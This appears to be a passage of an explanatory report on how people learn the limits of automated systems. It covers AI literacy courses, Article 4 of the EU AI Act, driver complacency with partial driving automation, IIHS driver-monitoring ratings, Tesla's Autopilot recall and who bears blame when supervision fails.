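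Some evidence from cars supports this approach. Carney and colleagues cite interviews and driving records that suggest people learn most about a driver-assistance system from situations that challenge their understanding of it. On the road, those situations arrive without warning and can be dangerous. A video or simulation can show the same failure safely, along with the moments before it, which the owner has to learn to recognise. By contrast, when a robot strains at a cup to show that it can't lift it, people see the limit only once the robot has reached it.

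The method can only teach people about failures that the maker has recorded, and a robot may encounter new objects in a new home. Its owner would also need a new lesson after any software update that changed where the robot fails.

### General AI literacy

Most AI courses do not teach the limits of a particular system. The EU's AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. In its guidance *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur suggests building this literacy in stages. Staff would start with basic terms, the history of AI, the main technologies and general risks. They would then learn about the systems their organisation uses, and finally receive training for their own role.

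School lessons are often more superficial. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) cites a review of 126 school activities about machine learning. In almost 60% of the review's entries on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, pupils only used a finished system, pressed buttons or applied a model. Open-ended creation appeared twice. A pupil can train an image-recognition program in a web browser without finding out how it learns or why it makes mistakes.

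In one example from Haritz and colleagues, pupils sort animal cards by features such as body shape, draw the rules as a decision tree and write them as a program. They also change the cards and the rules to see what happens. A pupil who has watched their own rules misclassify a new animal has a reason to expect that other systems will fail on unfamiliar cases. Haritz and colleagues argue that lessons like this would help people calibrate their trust, but they present no experiment that tests this.

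Research on how AI literacy affects reliance has mixed results. According to Haritz and colleagues, people with more AI literacy tend to trust a system less when they cannot see how it works, while people who see more practical value in AI tend to rely on it more. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants with more AI literacy expected slightly more of their assistant. These findings do not show what effect a course would have, because people who already know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways.

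Teaching people to trust a system less can make their work less accurate. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and an employee working alone would get 75% right on any kind of question. An employee who always follows the assistant gets 90 right. A course that makes them distrust the assistant in general might lead them to reject 20 answers at random, 18 of them correct, and answer those questions themselves. Their total would fall to 87. If the course taught them that eight of the ten errors occur in 20 questions about recent changes in the law, they could answer only those 20 themselves and get 93 right.

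General courses can teach people that AI systems make confident mistakes and that success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. They can't teach where a particular company's assistant goes wrong unless someone has tested it. They may also leave people with more confidence than knowledge, the problem Carney and colleagues found in drivers. A course could check for this by asking participants to predict which answers from a real system are wrong and to rate how sure they are of each prediction.

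### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act has required organisations to act on AI literacy since 2 February 2025. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, which use them. The original text, which DATUREX reproduces, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them.

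The EU amended the article in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the law's formal name as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organisations now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They still have to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect. But the article now states that they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

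The duty therefore survives in a weaker form. 9am (2026), a blog for freelancers, quotes the official explanation for the change, that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. It also quotes European Commission guidance, updated the day the amendment took effect, that national authorities would supervise and enforce the article from 2 August 2026 and could impose penalties. The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this duty.

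No particular course, certificate or officer is compulsory. The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to keep records of what they do, and warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if it leads to harm. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written before the amendment, says that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough in many cases. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

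Article 4 leaves out many of the people who most need to know a machine's limits. The consolidated law in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* does not count people who use AI for private purposes as deployers, so nobody has to train the owner of a household robot or someone who asks a chatbot about their medication at home. Article 4 does not cover bystanders either, although the Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI.

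Both versions of the article concern what staff know, but the driver experiments suggest that people can know more without making better decisions. An employer could meet the duty with a general course and a quiz. The employer would learn more by giving staff old cases from the system they use, including some that the system got wrong, and recording which of its answers they accept.

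## Understanding compared with safeguards built into the machine

Employees who know exactly where an AI system goes wrong can still miss its errors if they have stopped checking its work. Similarly, knowing that they need to watch the road does not keep drivers alert through uneventful hours. A safeguard, such as a camera that monitors the driver's attention, prevents or limits misuse regardless of what the user believes.

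### Why informed drivers stop watching

Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving car division, where his team trained people to step in when a test car made a mistake. In his own Tesla, he first used Full Self-Driving only on highways. Then he tried it on a local road, it worked well, and it became a habit. Krikorian recounts in *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026) that the car was turning on a residential street when the steering wheel jerked and the car slowed unexpectedly. His hands were on the wheel and he took over, but the car hit a wall. He had a concussion, and his children in the back were unhurt.

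Krikorian doesn't know what the software did and doesn't claim it caused the crash. His account is more useful as evidence about attention, because he had worked on this problem professionally and still "got lulled anyway".

People lose attention during long, uneventful monitoring, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Krikorian cites an IIHS study in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control. He also cites research showing that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally when an automated system hands back control. In a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver did not touch the wheel in the six seconds before the car hit a concrete barrier.

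In September 2026, the New York Times reported experts' warnings about automation complacency. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* summarises the argument that self-driving systems can become more dangerous as they improve. Guy Mangiamele, who directs a car-testing firm, warned that a system might go 500 or 1,000 miles without a mistake but would eventually make one.

Improving a driving system makes driving more dangerous only if drivers' attention falls faster than the number of failures. In the invented example below, the system improves in steps while its drivers catch a smaller share of its failures.

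| Miles between failures | Failures in a million miles | Share the driver catches | Failures the driver misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | None | 1 |

When the system improves from one failure every 1,000 miles to one every 10,000, drivers miss twice as many failures. At one failure every million miles, they catch none but are still safer than at the start. On these figures, complacency does the most harm when a system is reliable enough that drivers pay less attention but still fails often enough to need them. To find the real figures, researchers would have to record how often drivers catch failures on the road.

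Waymo's robotaxis don't rely on a person in the car to supervise them. In July 2026, IIHS reported that their crash rates were 68% lower than those of human drivers. Waymo runs its own fleet with help from remote staff, so the result doesn't show that a privately owned car would be safe without its driver's attention.

Drivers can crash because they wrongly think the system is on, as well as through complacency. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Full Self-Driving for years, told reporters in August 2026 that he had bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly thinking the system was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. Years of good performance may have made him complacent, but a clear signal that the system was off might have corrected his mistake.

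### Why removing a hazard ranks above warning people about it

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and people, and they use warnings and training for the risk that remains. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to follow this order. For a robot arm in a workshop, removing the hazard could mean using motors too weak to injure anyone. A guard could be a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close. The maker would rely on a sign and a safety course only for the risk that these measures leave.

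The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. For a warning to prevent an accident, someone has to see it, understand it, remember it, recognise the dangerous situation and act in time. If people managed each of these five steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would work only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59). A sensor that worked 90% of the time would prevent many more accidents. It would also protect a tired worker who had forgotten the training and a visitor who had never received it.

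Warnings are still necessary because guards have gaps and some hazards are part of the job. For example, a robot needs strong motors to lift a heavy crate, and strong motors can injure people. But a maker who follows this order can't substitute a warning for a guard it could reasonably have fitted.

General Motors removes some of the hazard by allowing Super Cruise to work hands-free only on mapped roads. Automatic emergency braking is a guard, since it can stop the car even if the driver has never heard of it. Driver monitoring is partly a warning, because it gives alerts that drivers can ignore, and partly a guard, because it can also slow the car and prevent them from turning the automation back on.

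The same order can apply to AI agents. A developer could deny an agent the ability to delete files, keep a backup of everything it deletes, or ask the user to approve each deletion. Approval requests do little to protect a tired user who accepts them all, but a backup would still let that user recover the files. Safeguards against bad AI advice are harder to build, because software that withholds doubtful answers also withholds many correct ones.

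### How driver monitoring works

A monitoring system first has to detect that the driver has stopped supervising. A camera can track the direction of the driver's head and eyes, and sensors can check for hands on the wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car issues increasingly forceful alerts. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should slow down.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets time limits for these steps. The distances in the table are for a car still travelling at 60 mph.

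| Time since the driver disengaged | Distance travelled | What the car should have done |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 270 metres | Started two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual message |
| 20 seconds | 540 metres | Added a third kind of alert or begun to slow down |
| 35 seconds | 940 metres | Begun to slow down in every case |

A car whose driver ignores all the alerts should also call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

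IIHS engineers tested whether they could fool the driver monitoring. They covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. The system should have refused to switch on or, if it was already on, issued an alert.

Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None passed all the detection tests. Ford's two systems came close but didn't detect when the driver's hands were full. The Mercedes-Benz system had no camera pointed at the driver.

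Alerts and emergency procedures varied just as much. When a test driver looked away while holding the foam block in both hands, Lexus Teammate, the system rated acceptable, began audible and visual alerts after four seconds and started slowing the car after 16. Seven other systems did not issue two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Only GM's Super Cruise met all the emergency requirements. Two Genesis systems and another Lexus system took no emergency action even when the driver ignored repeated warnings.

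At least one system did well in each category, so IIHS concluded that solutions already existed and that some makers might need only a software update. Makers have had time to improve their systems since these tests in March 2024. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall.

The ratings measure whether a car has certain safeguards, not how many crashes they prevent. Even a system that met every time limit could miss a short lapse. A driver who looked away for the six seconds before the Mountain View crash might have received no alert from a system that waited the full ten seconds. A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

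### Shared steering

Another way to keep drivers attentive is to give them something to do. Unlike Autopilot and Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist keeps lane centring on while the driver steers, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 regular users, who watched videos from the driver's point of view and said what they would do.

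In one video, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer, with its wheels touching the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed. Drivers used to cooperative steering were 40% less likely than owners of other systems to plan on staying hands-free when passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. They were also 26% and 29% more likely, respectively, to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

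Participants tended to believe that their own system kept helping after they steered, even when it didn't. The groups planned to act differently despite having similar beliefs about this feature. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they then have to turn the system back on. Drivers may have picked up a habit from the system's design without accurately understanding how it works.

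Each group included owners of one make that allowed hands-free driving and owners of one that didn't, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the result. But people chose their own cars, and the survey recorded what they said they would do. A road experiment in which researchers assigned drivers to each kind of steering would be stronger evidence.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

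IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents more crashes than simpler features already do, although some carmakers promote it as a way to improve safety. The main new study, *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), compared police-reported crash rates for BMW and Nissan vehicles with different equipment in 17 US states. The table shows the results for front-to-rear crashes involving the Nissan Rogue.

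| Equipment | Crash rate compared with Rogues without crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

ProPILOT Assist seems to help, but something else about the cars or their drivers probably explains at least part of the difference in crash rates. Cicchino found that Rogues with the system also had lower crash rates on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use it. Better headlights may be one reason, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

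These vehicles were 5 to 11 years old in 2024, and newer systems may work better. The records also showed what equipment a car had but not whether it was on, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Cicchino cites a separate study of Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways, and a reanalysis of Tesla's figures in which accounting for motorway driving reduced Autopilot's apparent advantage.

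Newer figures are inconclusive. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with its driver assistance on in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The company compared this with national statistics, but its cars and the roads where people use the system may differ from the average. Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe new US filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from them.

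The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. This fits the engineers' ranking, since emergency braking acts when danger arises and doesn't require the driver to supervise it. Partial automation changes the driver's job for the whole journey, so lost attention may cancel out some of its benefits.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA investigated Autopilot crashes and found that the system's checks on drivers' attention were too weak. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five changes Tesla made in its December 2023 recall.

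| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that the automatic steering is off | An optional setting that also turns off cruise control when the driver overrides the steering, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after it starts |
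| Drivers repeatedly fail to pay attention | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, about 99%, had the update by January 2026. Few training programmes could reach so many drivers. But in cars already on the road, the setting meant to prevent confusion about steering was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. Its benefit therefore depended on drivers knowing about it and wanting it.

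In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Of the 20 crashes it had found involving updated cars, nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental override of the steering. These proportions were almost the same among the 467 earlier crashes, so the update had not clearly eliminated any one type. But an update that prevented half the crashes of every type would also have left the proportions unchanged. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update, which would make it possible to compare crash rates.

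In early tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome.

### Who takes the blame

When supervision fails, people often blame the supervisor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from its designers.

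Krikorian applies the argument to Tesla. After the Mountain View crash, the company pointed out that the car's logs showed no action by the driver. When a Tesla using driver assistance killed two people in California in 2019, prosecutors used its logs against the driver. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a death and awarded $243 million, which Krikorian describes as the first major verdict to hold the company accountable.

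One risk of public education is that once a company has explained a system's limits, it can more easily blame a driver who forgets them. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* makes a similar criticism of the word "supervised", calling it "a legal shield, not a safety solution". The word accurately describes the driver's job but doesn't make it easier.

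Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that transport specialists ranked misuse and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems, and quotes a call for the systems to be "really explained to the end-user". Explanation may help, but the word "misuse" puts the focus on the driver. NHTSA called the misuse of Autopilot "foreseeable", and a company can guard against behaviour it foresees, so the maker is also responsible.

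Users sometimes deserve blame. Shanahan took full responsibility for his crash, and someone who deliberately covers a monitoring camera has chosen to take a risk. Keeping drivers ignorant so that the maker remains responsible would be dangerous, but companies can explain a system's limits and still accept liability when it fails. In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD said it would pay for damage from crashes involving its self-parking feature, without affecting the driver's insurance or record. Parking is much less dangerous than driving at speed, but the promise gives BYD a financial reason to prevent failures.

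### How people misunderstand and defeat safeguards

A safeguard can also create false beliefs. Someone who expects an alert whenever they look away may look away more often, without knowing that the alert can take ten seconds. In the shared-steering survey, many owners wrongly thought their car would keep steering after they adjusted its position. Some systems that IIHS tested switched off without an alert when the driver unfastened their seat belt. The shutdown was meant to prevent unsafe use, but a driver who didn't notice it could think the car was still steering.

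People can also defeat safeguards on purpose, by covering a camera or turning off an inconvenient setting. Makers can prevent some of this by designing the automation not to run when the camera is blocked. They can also reduce unnecessary alerts, which give drivers more reason to look for a workaround.

Users therefore need to understand the safeguard as well as the machine. This is a smaller task than learning every situation where the automation might fail. A driver mainly needs to know what the monitoring can't detect, how long it waits before responding, and how to tell that the automation is off. Carmakers could test this by asking new owners to predict what the car will do when they look down, steer or unfasten their seat belt.

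The monitoring would miss some mistakes. Carscoops describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night and said her car had kept her from hitting a pedestrian. Tesla has promoted its system as "a guardian angel", and it may well have helped her. But she could keep her eyes on the road, receive no alerts, and still be unable to see a pedestrian that the car had missed.
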